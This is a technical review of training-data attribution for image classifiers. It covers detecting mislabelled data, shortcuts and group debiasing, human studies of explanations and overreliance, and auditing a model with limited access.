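| KNN-Shapley | Labels of the nearest embeddings | 0.760 |
| Data value embedding | Gradients from the whole training run | 0.667 |
| Influence functions | Gradients and curvature | 0.654 |
| Datamodels | Outputs of 1,000 retrained networks | 0.520 |
| TRAK | Compressed gradients | 0.511 |

KNN-Shapley scores a training image by how much it helps a nearest-neighbour vote reach the right label, so an image whose label clashes with its neighbours' labels scores low. This method is close to a plain similarity search, and it did best. Data value embedding, the paper's proposed method, was not reliably better than influence functions. Datamodels and TRAK were barely better than guessing, though both may need more networks than were used (1,000 for datamodels and one for TRAK).

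The attribution methods tested in *Integrated Influence* all did about equally well at finding mislabelled images among 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10% of the labels flipped. Li and colleagues rescaled the self-influence scores by the sum of the highest ones, and found that using the top 10 scores worked best for a ResNet-18 and the top 100 for a vision transformer. A developer can't choose the number of scores this way, because comparing the results requires knowing which labels are wrong.

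None of these results shows that attribution finds more wrong labels in image data than the training loss does. Wang, Song and colleagues did not include the loss in their comparison. Zhu and Cangelosi prefer self-influence because it has a firmer basis in theory, but that doesn't guarantee that it finds more wrong labels. George and colleagues made the right kind of comparison, testing many detectors with the same features and underlying model, but they used text and tables. Until somebody does the same for images, it makes sense to sort the training set by loss first, since this takes very little computation. Attribution is easier to justify when the developer has a particular error to explain, because the loss on a training image doesn't show which predictions that image affected.

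### Flipped digits and flipped X-rays

Randomly flipped labels are easy to find with self-influence because similar images rarely share the same wrong label. If annotators repeatedly mislabel the same kind of image, the model can learn the error from the other examples, so leaving out any one of these images changes little.

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) study labelling bias, in which one group gets wrong labels more often than others. They score each training image by its average influence on all the test images that the network misclassified, rather than by self-influence. In a set of about 11,800 handwritten 4s and 9s, they relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. At a suitable threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the relabelled digits and only 0.4% of the others. About 96% of the roughly 1,100 flagged images were mislabelled.

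They then repeated the experiment with CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, after changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. X-rays with changed labels again tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones did too, so no threshold separated the two groups nearly as well as before.

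For each dataset, Jørgensen and colleagues show one misclassified test image with the ten training images that pushed the network furthest from the right answer. All ten digit images had flipped labels, but only three of the ten X-rays did. About 17% of the training images labelled "4" were really 9s, so ten chosen from them at random would all be flipped about once in 50 million draws. The digit example is therefore strong evidence that the scores identified a cause of that error, though it covers only one error.

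Finding three flipped X-rays out of ten is weak evidence that the method detects something in X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues also regard this result as more than chance, because they say that 20% of the training labels were flipped. At that rate, however, ten random X-rays would include at least three flipped ones about 32% of the time. They actually flipped 20% of the positive X-rays only, so the share in the whole training set was smaller. If half of the X-rays were positive, the share would be 10%, and ten random X-rays would include at least three flipped ones about 7% of the time. The comparison of scores across the whole training set is a better reason to think that the method detects something.

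The gap suggests that success on digits doesn't reliably predict success on realistic data, but the reason is unclear. The X-ray experiment had a harder task, a deeper network and a cruder calculation, which used only the curvature of the last layer. Jørgensen and colleagues say that the last-layer calculation may be a cause, and that the network may never have learned the complex structures in the X-rays. Some of the seven unflipped X-rays had odd patterns or artifacts, which fits the tendency of influence functions to select outliers. Others may have been mislabelled before the experiment began, since medical labels are rarely perfect.

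Real labelling bias would also be harder to find than the planted kind. To use the method, the developer has to know which test predictions are wrong. If the same annotators labelled the test images, many of the 9s in the test set would also be labelled "4", and the predictions of a network that had learned the bias would appear correct. The developer therefore needs at least a small set of test images that somebody else has labelled carefully.

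### A patch on the dogs

A shortcut can cause errors even if every label is right. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. In one such test image, Grad-CAM, a common feature attribution method, highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square because the image didn't contain one. The most influential training images for that test image were of sheep with the square, and the heatmaps on them highlighted the square.

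Bacha and George tested how this depends on the strength of the shortcut by training small networks on three CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, ships and automobiles). They put a coloured patch in the lower right corner of some of the dogs and varied the share of patched dogs in 17 steps from 0% to 100%, training a new network each time. As the share rose, the networks misclassified more test images of ships to which the patch had been added. Accuracy on dogs without the patch also fell, but only when nearly all the training dogs had it.

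For each of the 17 networks, the researchers took five patched ships and found the ten training images that counted most against the right answer for each ship, giving 50 heatmaps per network. They then measured what share of the brightest 10% of pixels in each heatmap lay inside the patch. This share rose as the patch became more common, so the heatmaps increasingly highlighted the real cause of the errors.

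The interpretation of these shares depends on the size of the patch. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the brightest 10% is about 102 pixels. A 5-by-5-pixel patch would contain 2.4% of those by chance and at most about 25%. The share could rise because the heatmaps highlight the patch more strongly, or because a training set with more patched dogs is likely to put more of them among the ten opposing images. Reporting the share for patched dogs alone would separate these two effects. Another useful control would be to put the patch on an equal share of images in all three classes. The patch would then not help predict the class, so the heatmaps should not highlight it.

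Bacha and George also tested the heatmaps without a planted shortcut. They chose 50 CIFAR-10 test images and, for each, 20 supporting images from data held back from training. They blanked out all but the 20% of pixels that were brightest in a supporting image's heatmap, took one training step on the result, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% of pixels raised it by 0.08. The heatmaps therefore identify pixels that matter for a single step. When 70% of the pixels were kept, the difference between the heatmap and random selections was too small to distinguish from zero.

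A square in a fixed corner is about the easiest shortcut to recognise. Snow behind wolves is harder to recognise because it covers much of the picture and varies between photographs. A developer would need many heatmaps to notice it, and might attribute the result to chance.

### Removing images that harm the worst-served group

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses the scores to choose which images to remove, without inspection. One task is to classify photographs of faces as old or young. If old men and young women are over-represented in the training set, the network can use gender as a shortcut for age and do badly on old women and young men. The aim is to raise the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

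D3M needs a small validation set with group labels. It computes TRAK scores for every validation image, usually from 100 networks, and averages them within each group. This gives every training image one score per group, positive if the image helps that group. D3M then averages these scores over the groups, weighting each group by e raised to the power of the group's loss. It removes all training images whose average is negative and trains the classifier again.

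Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.5. Their weights are 1.22 and 4.48, or 21% and 79% of the total. A training image with a score of +0.02 for the first group and −0.01 for the second has a weighted score of 0.21 × 0.02 − 0.79 × 0.01 ≈ −0.004, so D3M removes it, although it helps the first group twice as much as it harms the second.

For cases without any group labels, Jain and colleagues look for the direction in which the lists of scores vary most within a class. They treat the validation images at one end of it as a separate group. The assumption is that a group with its own problem also depends on its own set of training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three image datasets with a known shortcut:

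| Method | Images that need group labels | Age of faces | Blond hair | Water and land birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% |
| D3M with inferred groups | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Extra weight for misclassified training images (JTT) | Validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Discarding images until groups are equal | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% |
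| Extra weight for small groups | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% |

JTT is the most informative comparison for attribution because it has the same group labels as D3M and uses a signal much like the training loss, namely whether the network gets a training image wrong. D3M did better on all three datasets, by 8 to 24 points. Some of this gain may come from removing images instead of reweighting them, but the result is the best evidence so far that attribution adds something to simpler signals. The task also suits attribution, since the developer wants to improve particular predictions rather than find wrong labels in general.

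These results don't depend on whether the individual TRAK scores are faithful, because Jain and colleagues measured accuracy after retraining. On the age task, balancing the groups would have removed 2.4 times as many images as D3M did. But the images that D3M removes can be good photographs with correct labels. A developer who removes them should check accuracy on every group, including groups that aren't labelled in the validation set.

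### Naming the fault and generating new images

Chai, Qi and colleagues bring people back into the procedure in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*. They use "attribution" to mean feature attribution, so they make heatmaps of misclassified images and don't trace predictions to training images. In their example, a network classifies an art studio as a museum, and the heatmap highlights a leather bag. A paid annotator records "leather bag" as the misleading concept and "camera" as the one the network should have used. Chai and colleagues then use an image generator to make pictures of art studios with cameras, add some of them to the training set, and retrain the network. They favour pictures for which the network's prediction is uncertain and that don't resemble the misleading concepts.

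The method was tested on twelve kinds of indoor scenes, with annotations for 240 images. Adding 1,500 selected generated pictures raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%, and adding 2,000 raised it slightly less. But adding 2,000 generated pictures without selection lowered accuracy to 85.25%.

Chai and colleagues also replaced the annotators with GPT-4, a language model, and reached only 87.42% with 1,500 pictures. They conclude that human involvement remains crucial. But they asked GPT-4 to list typical concepts for each scene, while the annotators looked at the network's errors with heatmaps, so the annotators may have done better because they had more information. The experiment also measures only the network's final accuracy, not whether the annotators understood the errors.

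The heatmap can't show whether the network learned to associate leather bags with museums, or from which images. Training-data attribution could help by finding the training images that most oppose "art studio" for this query. If many of them show museums with leather bags, the annotator's explanation becomes more likely, and the developer could change those images instead of generating new ones. Otherwise, the bag may have been incidental, and 1,500 pictures of cameras would address a different problem.

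## Experiments with people who are shown training images

To find out whether training images help people, researchers have to give people a task, show training images to some and something else to the others, and compare how well the groups do. One task is to decide whether a classifier's label is right, as a doctor must with a label for a scan.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

For *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 people online to judge labels from ResNet-34, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. About half saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the others saw only dogs, from a collection with 120 breeds. Participants saw the network's label and confidence for each photograph and said whether the label was right. After some practice, each person answered 30 test questions.

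Each participant worked with one of five displays. The simplest showed only the label and the confidence score. Two added a heatmap made with a feature attribution method. One of these used Grad-CAM, and the other used Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its label high. The fourth added a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The fifth added three training images.

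The researchers chose these images by taking the training images with the predicted label and selecting the three most similar to the query, as measured in the network's last convolutional layer. When the network classified a photograph of a bee eater as a "lorikeet", for example, participants saw three lorikeets. Images chosen this way always pass the identical class test, but nothing suggests that they affected the prediction more than other training images of lorikeets did.

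Before every question, all participants also saw a definition of the label and three random training images with that label, so even those given only a confidence score had seen what a lorikeet looks like. The experiment therefore measures how much similar training images help people who have already seen random ones.

The table shows the results for unaltered photographs, half of which the network had labelled wrongly.

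| Display | ImageNet, right labels accepted | ImageNet, wrong labels rejected | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
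| Three similar training images | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, people who saw similar training images did slightly better with both right and wrong labels. This makes sense for mistakes like confusing bee eaters and lorikeets, because anyone can see that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack. Heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

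When the photos were of dogs, seeing training images made people more likely to accept the classifier's label, whether or not it was right. People who saw them rejected only a third of the wrong labels, while people who saw just the confidence score rejected 42%. The training images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and most people can't tell such breeds apart, so they took three similar dogs as confirmation of the label.

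These differences are uncertain, because each group had only about 30 people. The test also included adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the network fail. With these included, people who saw training images were right 76.1% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the confidence score. On dogs, people who saw training images did worse, at 57.2% compared with 61.7%. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen report the loss on dogs as statistically significant, but don't list the gain on ImageNet among their significant results. A t-test on the published averages and spreads gives p-values of about 0.10 for the loss and 0.05 for the gain, so the choice of test matters and neither result is secure.

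Eleven machine-learning researchers were also tested on ImageNet. The six who saw training images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. This suggests that experts, like laypeople, do better with training images than with heatmaps. But none of the experts worked with the confidence score alone, so we can't tell whether either display helped them.

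Researchers often test heatmaps without human participants by checking whether they overlap the object a person would point to, which is a test of plausibility. In the heatmap results, scores on three such tests barely predicted whether people judged the label correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, and for most combinations of method and dataset it was close to zero.

### When accepting more labels is an advantage

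Half of the labels in the table were wrong, but the network is right about 77% of the time on the full set of dog photographs. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen weighted the results to match the usual mix of easy and hard photographs, people who saw similar training images had the highest estimated accuracy, at 82.9%. This was higher than the 81.1% accuracy of an automatic rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 50%.

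Most of this gain comes from easy photographs that the network labelled correctly with high confidence. These photographs make up 71% of the weighted total. Seeing training images raised the share of their labels that people accepted from 86.7% to 97.5%, which adds 7.7 percentage points to the overall accuracy.

Whether this reassurance helps depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the table, people who saw training images accepted right dog labels 4.4 percentage points more often and rejected wrong ones 8.7 points less often. If those changes stayed the same at other error rates, the images would improve people's overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 34% of the labels were wrong.

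This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong label is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the limit falls to about 14%, and the images would do more harm than good with this network. That weighting roughly fits a doctor who misses a disease because a row of scans looked reassuring. Experiments need to report results for right and wrong predictions separately, because one overall accuracy figure isn't enough to decide whether to show the images.

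### Training images that decide the label

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested classifiers that use the displayed training images to choose a label, unlike the classifier in the dog experiment. About 700 people judged labels for ImageNet photographs or for birds of 200 species, with about 60 people for each combination of display and dataset. Again, half the labels were wrong, and everyone first saw a few pictures of the predicted class.

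The displays came from different classifiers:

- *No training images.* An ordinary ResNet-50 gave a label and a confidence score.
- *Nearest neighbours.* A nearest-neighbour classifier took a vote among 20 training images. The display showed up to five of the images with the winning label.
- *Matched patches.* Starting from the 50 nearest training images, the classifier called CHM-Corr compared small patches of each with patches of the query. It ranked the images again by the five best-matching pairs, then predicted the most common label among the top 20. The display showed five images with that label and boxes around the matching patches.

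Another group saw CHM-Corr's training images with the boxes hidden. A similar classifier, EMD-Corr, matched the patches in a different way. The table shows how people did on the bird images. Some of its figures are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, which is possible because half the labels were right.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
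|---|---|---|---|
| No training images | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| CHM-Corr images, boxes hidden | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr images with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Showing people nearest neighbours had much the same effect for birds as for dogs. People accepted almost all the labels, including two thirds of the wrong ones. The images shown had counted as votes for the label, so they were faithful to the classifier's last step, but that didn't help people catch its mistakes.

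The boxes seem to have helped more than the choice of images. With the boxes hidden, people did about as well as those who saw no training images, but with the boxes they rejected over half of the wrong labels. In one case, both classifiers mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the nearest neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it. The boxes show people where to look, and a box on a patch of background may also show that the match is poor. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest this second explanation but didn't test it separately. It would also explain why people with boxes rejected more of the right labels.

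The results were reversed on ImageNet, where people who saw no training images did best, with 81.6%, and those who saw nearest neighbours did worst, with 75.8%. Showing or hiding the boxes made no significant difference. Similar images had helped on ImageNet in the earlier experiment, which is better evidence about the effect of the images alone because it used the same network and photographs for every display. Here the classifiers made different mistakes, some easier to spot than others. Their confidence scores also differed, since the ResNet-50's score was a probability and the others' scores were the share of the 20 votes.

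Comparing whole systems is still useful to an organisation that has to choose one. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also calculated what would happen if each classifier handled the photographs it was confident about and people judged the rest. For birds, people working with nearest neighbours lowered the system's accuracy from 87.4% to 86.7%. People working with CHM-Corr were the best at catching mistakes, though they also had more to catch. They raised that system's accuracy from 85.5% to 86.3%, which was still below the 87.5% that the ordinary ResNet-50 reached with people's help and no training images.

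### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a classifier's label when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting the label when it is right. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other without helping people tell right labels from wrong ones.

When half the labels are wrong, someone who judged perfectly would accept 50%, so a higher overall acceptance rate is a warning sign of overreliance. People who saw nearest neighbours of birds accepted 82%, compared with 74% for those who saw no training images. The rate at which people reject wrong labels measures overreliance more directly, but a person who rejects everything would score 100% on it.

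We can avoid both problems by subtracting the share of wrong labels that people accept from the share of right labels that they accept. Somebody who accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses gets zero on average, and a perfect judge gets 100 points. Similar training images raised this difference from 46 to 53 points on ImageNet but lowered it from 17 to 13 on dogs. For birds, nearest neighbours barely changed it, from 31 to 30, and CHM-Corr's boxes raised it to 39. So the boxes made people better at telling right labels from wrong ones as well as more suspicious, while the neighbours mainly made them accept labels more often.

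When someone in the experiments on dogs and birds accepted a wrong label, the display may have misled them, or they may have made the same mistake without it. The experiments can't show which happened for an individual answer. Researchers could learn more by asking for people's own answer before showing them the classifier's label, then counting how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one and how often they did the reverse.

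One likely cause of overreliance is that viewers saw only training images with the predicted label. If the network labels a photograph of a Gordon setter as a mountain dog and the display shows only mountain dogs, the viewer can't compare the photograph with other breeds. Adding a row of Gordon setters would let the viewer judge which breed fits better. The doctor interviewed about lung scans similarly wanted to know why the model had rejected other diagnoses. A display could show the nearest training images from each of the two or three most probable classes, although this only works if the true class is among them and the viewer can see the difference.

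### Similar images are not estimated causes

Neither experiment included a group that saw training images ranked by their estimated effect on the prediction, so the results apply to similarity-based explanations and don't directly measure the value of faithful attribution. Even the neighbours that voted for a bird's label faithfully explained only the voting step.

Showing people training images chosen by influence might help them catch more of the network's mistakes. If a mislabelled training image pushed the network towards the wrong answer, seeing it would give people a good reason to reject the predicted label. A similarity search restricted to the predicted class might never find images that pushed the network away from that class. But choosing by influence can also favour unusual images or images from other classes, which might make people reject correct labels.

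A direct comparison would use the same classifier and queries for everyone, and randomly assign people to see no training images, random images of the predicted class, images similar to the query, or images with a large effect on the prediction. The researchers would have to check those effects by retraining the classifier. They would also need enough queries for which the similar images differ from the images with a large effect, since otherwise those two groups would see almost the same thing.

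The experiment would have to be larger than these two. In the first ImageNet experiment, accuracy typically varied between people by 6 to 8 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 100 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. Groups of 30 can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

### Looking for faults with heatmaps

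A developer has to judge a whole model rather than one label. Two experiments tested whether explanations help with this, but they used only heatmaps on the input image, so they are indirect evidence about whether showing training images helps.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine they were product testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound, and the researchers had introduced a fault into the others.

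People firmly rejected one faulty model that had learned from mislabelled images, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the kind of heatmap. But most of them said they had relied on the model's predictions, which were visibly wrong. The heatmaps could hardly have helped, because in a separate test by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps for an image looked much the same whether the network had learned it with the right label or the wrong one.

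Another model had learned to rely on the background. Its heatmaps did reveal this, since the researchers' measurements showed that they highlighted the background. Most participants noticed that the heatmap didn't mark the part they expected. Even so, their median ratings were 2 or 3 and some would still have recommended the model, so seeing something odd in the heatmap evidently didn't convince them that the model was unfit for sale.

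This difference matters for training-data attribution because developers most need an explanation when a model relies on a shortcut. Such a model can give right answers as long as the shortcut is present, so its predictions may not reveal the fault. Training images could make the fault easier to see, for example if every influential image of a wolf shows it standing in snow. But this experiment gives no reason to assume that people who saw such a pattern would act on it.

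In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested people with some machine learning experience. The experiment used two models meant to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correct labels, and the other on a faulty training set whose positive examples were cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples of the models' predictions, then chose the better model for several situations and for individual pictures. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer.

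Some people saw no heatmaps, and others saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, both feature attribution methods. Another group saw "oracle" heatmaps that the researchers had invented to reveal the solution. In the first task, the difference between the two models' oracle heatmaps always indicated the right answer.

| Display | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
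| SmoothGrad, with the examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, with examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, with examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, with examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study had 42 usable participants across seven conditions, or about six in each, so only very large effects could have reached significance. The results therefore don't show that heatmaps are useless. But even people shown the oracle, which gave them the answer, got a quarter of the questions wrong. They hadn't learned how to read it, and their descriptions of what it meant varied widely.

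The participants' written descriptions are firmer evidence. In the blur task, when the model had found no train or bus, blurring the picture didn't change its answer. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed this, but only three of the 24 who saw Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad did. A gap that large in the same direction would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time, though the researchers examined several patterns and this is the most extreme. People who concentrate on explaining individual pictures may miss a simple pattern across all of them. A developer who studies ten training images for one mistake and never looks at the other mistakes could miss what the mistakes have in common.

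### What an explanation contains and what people use

When an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, it may lack useful information, or people may fail to use what it contains. The researcher should change the explanation in the first case, and the display or the training people receive in the second. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to tell the two cases apart.

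They start from a decision with a measurable payoff, such as one point for every label judged correctly. They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often each piece of information goes with each outcome and always makes the best choice. This leads to three quantities:

- *Theoretic value.* How much better the ideal decision-maker does with all the information about a case than with only the overall odds.
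- *Human-complementary value.* How much better the ideal decision-maker does with all that information than with only the answers people gave without the explanation.
- *Behavioural value.* How much better real people do with the explanation than without it.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of a classifier's labels are wrong. An ideal decision-maker who knows only this is right 50% of the time. Seeing the photographs raises that to 95%, so the theoretic value is 45 points. People without an explanation are right 65% of the time. Given their answers but not the photographs, the ideal decision-maker would also be right 65% of the time, so the human-complementary value is 95 minus 65, or 30 points.

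The ideal decision-maker next sees people's answers and the explanation, but not the photographs. If accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, the explanation contains 10 points' worth of information that people didn't already have. If people who see the explanation reach only 66%, its behavioural value is 1 point, and the other 9 points went unused. But if the ideal decision-maker also gains only 1 point, making the explanation's content clearer through practice is unlikely to help people.

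The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. An explanation calculated from the picture and the prediction gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, because that decision-maker already extracts everything from the picture. Explanations can help people only because people miss some of that information. For example, the ideal decision-maker knows what a Gordon setter looks like, but a person who has never seen one can learn it from a labelled training photograph. The photograph may be useful even if it had no effect on the prediction.

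The framework also reveals a weakness in the dog experiment. Two thirds of the labels in that test were wrong, counting the adversarial images, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%. All five groups who judged dogs scored lower, between 57% and 62%. Guo and colleagues regard results below this baseline as a sign of poor task design, since telling people the odds could improve their performance. In this case, telling participants that most of the labels were wrong might have helped them more than any training image or heatmap.

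Guo and colleagues applied their method to deciding from chest X-rays whether to take a biopsy. They looked at two feature attribution methods and two kinds of training example, the nearest X-ray with the same predicted label and the nearest with a different one. On their own, the examples contained more information about the disease than the feature attributions did, but much less than the X-ray. No doctors took part. The researchers derived the doctors' decisions from radiology reports with a fixed rule, and none of the explanations added much to these decisions. The study therefore shows how to do the calculation but provides little evidence of what doctors would gain from similar X-rays.

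One published experiment tested whether explanations helped people spot fake hotel reviews. Showing people two similar training reviews raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points, highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised it by 10, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Each figure is uncertain by 3 or 4 points, so the three can't be clearly ranked. Still, if random highlights help nearly as much as real ones, most of the benefit probably doesn't come from what the explanation reveals about the model. An experiment with influential training images needs a similar control, such as random images with the same label.

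### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) propose using multimodal language models, which accept both text and pictures, in place of human participants. A researcher would give the model a description of the task and one of several explanations, then record its answer. The aim is to predict which explanation would help people most, not how many points they would score.

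One study adapted five published experiments and ran them on 14 models. For each model in each experiment, it calculated the rank correlation between how much the different explanations helped the model and how much they had helped people. The average correlation was 0.65, and every model had a positive average across the five experiments.

Only one of the five used nearest training examples to help people judge a classifier's predictions. Participants used census data to guess whether somebody earned more than $50,000. They did best with two similar training examples, next best with no advice from the classifier, and worst with a list of the features that mattered. The results from all 14 models correlated positively with this order, and four matched it exactly. But with only three conditions, a random order would correlate positively half the time. The 14 results also aren't independent,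 because models given the same materials are likely to make similar mistakes. The condition without advice also lacked the classifier's prediction, so comparing it with the others doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a language model should still rank explanations correctly when its errors are large, as long as they are similar for every explanation. In the dog experiment, people scored 61.7% with only a confidence score and 57.2% with similar training images. If a language model scored 80% and 83%, its errors would be 18.3 and 25.8 points. These differ by 7.5 points, more than the 4.5 points that separated the two groups of people, so the model's scores would favor similar training images even though they lowered people's scores.

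Images of similar dogs misled people because they couldn't tell the breeds apart, but a model that recognises the breeds wouldn't be misled in the same way. Kenny and colleagues had a related problem in a version of the task that used short biographies. The language models did so well without help that the explanations could make little difference, and this version was left out of the main results.

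They also found that about 100 responses recover 93% of the pairwise orderings in the same model's ranking from all its responses. This figure does not measure agreement with people's rankings. Asking one model 100 times makes its answer more precise, but does not show how 100 people with different knowledge and attention would respond.

The proposal has another limitation for research on training-data attribution. Kenny and colleagues report that the rankings are most reliable when the explanations differ in kind and have very different effects on people. Similar images and influential images are both shown as a row of photographs, and their effects may differ by only a few points. A good first test would be to repeat the experiments on everyday objects, dogs and birds with language models in place of people, to see whether the models also do better with similar images in some cases and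 worse in others. Until a model passes such a test, it is better suited to finding confusing instructions before a study than to choosing between the two kinds of image. Kenny and colleagues expect their method to complement tests with people, not replace them.

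## Auditing a classifier trained by someone else

The participants in these experiments could only accept or reject a label. An outside auditor can ask for more and usually has a more specific question. Suppose a hospital's classifier reports fluid around a patient's lung, a doctor disagrees, and the auditor has to find out whether faulty training data led to the prediction. Some of the 5,000 training scans might be mislabeled, the training set might contain too few patients like this one, or the company might have used scans it had no right to use.

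Attribution is most helpful for finding wrong labels. It can narrow the search to the 20 scans that most supported the prediction, and a radiologist can read those again without seeing the recorded labels. Finding a few mistakes doesn't settle the dispute, because the classifier might make the same prediction even after it is retrained on the corrected labels.

Attribution scores only the scans in the training set, so it is less helpful for finding what the set lacks. If the patient is a child and all the supporting scans show adults, the auditor has a reason to look further. But to find out whether the training set has too few children, the auditor has to count them, which requires the patients' ages, not attribution.

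The auditor can check whether the company used a particular scan by searching the training set for it. Attribution can then help estimate whether that scan affected the disputed prediction. The company may have used the scan improperly even if its attribution score is near zero.

Whoever trains the classifier may be able to distort the scores, so the auditor should check them by retraining wherever possible.

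### What each kind of access allows

Most attribution research assumes that the person asking also trained the model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) distinguish three situations in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. Someone with the training code can study the training procedure, someone with checkpoints can study one training run, and someone with only the final weights can study the finished network. All three need the training images. The table adds situations in which the auditor has less access.

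| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Images, training code and the right to retrain | Remove or relabel images and retrain; datamodels; TRAK with several networks | Would networks trained this way usually predict something else without these images? |
| Images, checkpoints and step sizes | TracIn, SOURCE | Which images moved the prediction during this run? |
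| Images and final weights | Influence functions, gradient and embedding similarity, DualXDA | Which images is this network sensitive to, and which does it treat as similar? |
| Images and a description of the network | Train a stand-in and attribute its predictions | Which images would matter to a similar network? |
| Images only | Check labels, count groups, search for look-alikes | Does the training set contain faults that might matter? |
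| The classifier, but no images | Alter the query image and watch the prediction | Does the prediction depend on, say, a mark in the corner of the scan? |

More access doesn't always help an auditor explain the disputed prediction, because retraining produces different networks from the one that made it. The final weights are the only item on the list specific to that network, so an auditor who can retrain should still ask for them.

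The training images are the hardest item to do without. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* doesn't cover the case where they are missing, because there would be no images to score. That leaves membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training set. The paper predicts that new laws will make training data more open, and mentions an EU rule requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to publish detailed summaries of it. A summary wouldn't be enough here, because the auditor needs the individual scans.

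### Sensitivity instead of contribution

An auditor with only the final weights can't go back and train the network without a certain image. Wei and colleagues therefore replace the question of how much the image contributed with the question of how sensitive the finished network is to it. Their standard for measuring this is further training. Starting from the final weights, they train the network a little more on all the images, and separately a little more on all the images except one:

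sensitivity to i = average over seeds of (query loss after further training without i − query loss after further training on everything)

The sign has the same meaning as for the leave-one-out effect.

Further training may lower the loss because the network had not finished learning, and comparing against further training on all the images corrects for this. Suppose the loss on the disputed scan is 0.36, and further training lowers it to 0.30 with all the images but only to 0.33 without image i. Comparing 0.33 with the original 0.36 would suggest that image i opposed the prediction. The correct comparison is with 0.30, which gives a sensitivity of +0.03, so the image supports the prediction.

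An image with low sensitivity may still have contributed a lot. A mislabelled scan might have led the network to associate a certain shadow with fluid early in training, and a few more passes without that scan may not remove the association. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure for an image the network has already fitted very well. For simple models with a single best solution, further training and retraining from scratch lead to the same solution, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

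For their image experiment, Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes. They chose 50 training images and 100 test images at random, then left out each of the 50 training images in turn and trained the model for up to ten more passes at a tenth of the original learning rate. With 100 seeds for each image, this took 5,000 runs. In the main analysis, they subtracted the average result for the 50 left-out images, because comparing with the full training set was unstable on some of their other datasets. An image that scores zero therefore had an average effect among the 50, which may not be zero.

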